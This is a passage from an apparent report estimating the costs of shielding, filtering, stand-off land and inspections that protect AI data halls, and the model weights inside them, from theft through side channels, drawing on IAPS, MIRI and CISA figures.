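An IAPS report that draws on 21 experts finds that building security in from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding it later, and sometimes necessary. Estimates of the added cost of waiting vary widely. By the Defense Nuclear Agency's figures, a shield in an existing building costs $1.46 million to $1.84 million, between 1.6 and 2 times the cost in a new one. The commercial site BEST EMP Solutions quotes talks by two specialists. One said hardening costs 3% to 4% of the total before construction and 10% to 20% afterward, and the other said 5% to 10% before and more than 30% afterward. By those figures, waiting multiplies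 the cost by roughly 2.5 to 7. The first speaker, William Radasky, is also a principal author of CISA's guidelines, so his percentages and CISA's are not independent evidence.

In the itemized 1980 figures, shielding an existing building cost more than shielding a new one. For the cheapest retrofit, all of the extra money went on tearing out and replacing partitions, wiring, plumbing and air conditioning. The shield itself (steel and ironworkers) cost about 7% less than in the new building. A data hall has far more wiring and pipework than a command building, so the extra cost of a retrofit could well be larger.

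Scaling the 1980 retrofit costs gives $10 million to $13 million for the reference hall, while assuming that a retrofit costs seven times as much as a new shield gives about $44 million. Emptying the hall for 26 weeks would add about $200 million in costs for idle racks. Retrofitting a welded shield is therefore hard to justify while the hall is full, and is better done when the operator is replacing the racks anyway.

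Boxes around the eight-rack units suit an existing hall much better. If workers need a week for each of the 50 units and the other 49 keep running, the job takes most of a year, but the lost computing equals only one week of the whole hall's, or $7.7 million. Filters at the hall's wall can also be installed in stages. If electricians shut down each of the 20 supplies for two days in turn, the lost computing comes to about $2.2 million. In either case, a training job has to run on fewer racks or pause, which may cost more than the idle racks alone.

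An operator should first measure how much shielding the existing walls provide, then decide which openings are worth spending money on. *A Cost-Effective Plan to Harden Existing Facilities*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, proposes a staged plan of this kind for electrical substations.

### Racks, megawatts and wall area

Costs grow with different things, so an operator can't scale the whole budget by the number of accelerators.

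The number of **racks** determines the cost of rack shields and their doors, jammers aimed at single racks, removing unwanted parts, and inspections. Doubling the racks doubles these costs, except when inspectors check a random sample, because the number of racks they must open then depends mostly on the fraction an attacker has altered.

Megawatts determine the cost of filters, coolant openings, batteries and the electricity for power floors. Replacing GB300 racks with Vera Rubin racks would raise the megawatts by almost 80% without changing the number of racks or the walls.

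**Wall area**, including the floor and ceiling, determines the cost of steel, welding and seam tests. The floor and ceiling make up 82% of the reference hall's surface, so doubling the floor area of a flat hall multiplies the surface by 1.9 and saves little per square meter of floor. Putting the reference hall's floor area on two stories would reduce the surface from 4,900 to about 3,300 m² and save roughly $2 million.

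The machines that create and store master keys cost about the same for one hall as for ten, but more racks require more gateways to load the weights.

A 100 m stand-off takes 6 hectares of land, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed farmland price of $10,000 per hectare, or $30 million near a city at $5 million per hectare.

### The measures compared

The table collects these figures for the reference hall. The range for hall filters starts from MIRI's totals, assuming that filter prices scale with power rather than the number of cables. The top of the range is twice MIRI's high estimate, to allow for filters that run at half their rating. Shares are fractions of the racks' $1.6 billion price.

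| Measure | Low to high cost | Share of racks | Effect on schedule | Channels covered | Retrofit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four shielded racks for keys, in two rooms | $1M to $2.4M | 0.06 to 0.15% | Small | Radio, light and airborne sound, for master keys | Yes | Awards for similar items |
| Eight-rack boxes with filters and jammers | $1.75M to $7.5M | 0.1 to 0.5% | Perhaps a week per unit | Radio, sound, power lines, coolant | Yes | Unbuilt design |
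| Shielded room for every eight racks | $20M to $58M | 1.3 to 3.6% | 11 months for one Canadian enclosure | Radio, light, airborne sound | Difficult | Awards for test chambers |
| 400 shielded racks | $20M or more | 1.2% or more | Nearly 3 years of tests for one crew | Radio, light, airborne sound | Difficult | One award, for a different enclosure |
| Hall shield, new | $6M to $16M | 0.4 to 1% | 26 weeks of welding, 14 of tests | Radio, light, airborne sound | See next row | Official estimates, one from 1980 |
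| Hall shield, existing hall | $10M to $44M, plus $200M in idle racks | 13 to 15% | Closes the hall | Radio, light, airborne sound | Only between rack generations | Scaled from the row above |
| Filters at the hall wall | $1.75M to $15M | 0.1 to 0.9% | Made to order | Power lines above 1 to 10 kHz | Yes, one supply at a time | No public price; inferred |
| Optical regeneration for training | $12.5M or more | 0.8% or more | Unknown | Hidden signals in fiber | Yes | Rough count of parts |
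| 100 m of controlled land | $0.06M to $30M | Up to 1.9% | None if bought with the site | Radio, magnetic, sound | Rarely | Assumed land prices |
| Stripping parts on site | $0.4M | 0.02% | 3,600 hours of work | Speakers, radios, lights | Yes | Assumed labor rate |
| 90% power floor | $3.5M a year | 0.2% a year | None | Large power swings | Yes | Simulation |
| Dummy workload | Up to $12M to $20M a year | Up to 0.8 to 1.3% a year | None | Large power swings | Yes | Measured slowdown |
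| Sweeps by specialists | About $0.5M a year | 0.03% a year | A week per sweep | Planted devices | Yes | One contract, guessed scope |
| Teardown of ten racks | $40M | 2.5% | Replacement racks | Hidden hardware | Yes | MIRI's rack price |

Most of the figures could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Usable prices for magnetic shielding and hall-wide radio monitoring don't seem to be public.

### Whether money is the obstacle

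MIRI concludes that manufacturing cost doesn't rule out any of the defenses it needs, but CISA names the cost of hardening as a critical factor for organizations that can tolerate hours or days of interruption. For a new AI hall, the figures in the table support MIRI's conclusion. A hall shield, filters at its wall and four shielded racks for keys would together cost between $9 million and $33 million, or 0.6% to 2.1% of the price of the accelerator racks.

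The weights are worth more than that. IAPS says frontier models result from investments of hundreds of millions of dollars. If a theft cost the company $300 million, the package would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of theft by 3 to 11 percentage points over the life of the hall. The company's loss may be smaller, because it can still use a model that has been stolen. IAPS also warns that private firms underinvest in security because others bear part of the harm, so a company might decline even a cheap measure.

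Filter supply is a more credible obstacle, but the evidence for it is thin. One hall needs 60 to 120 large filters if the operator installs them at the wall, or at least 9,600 small ones if every rack cable gets its own. A million accelerators would fill about 35 such halls and need 2,100 to 4,200 large filters or more than 330,000 small ones. Those are large quantities for an industry that works mostly by hand, and there seems to be no public figure for its capacity. MIRI proposes starting with the channels that need no hidden hardware, chiefly radio from ordinary parts and signals on power lines, and adding further defenses as production grows. Because power lines are among those first channels, a filter shortage could delay the start too. Filtering at the hall wall reduces the problem, and the operator can order those filters while the building is still being designed.

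In halls that are already running, the main obstacle to a welded shield is construction time, because each idle week costs more than the shield itself. Shielded racks are affordable to buy, at perhaps $20 million, but the main obstacle is the much heavier burden of keeping all their doors tight and tested.
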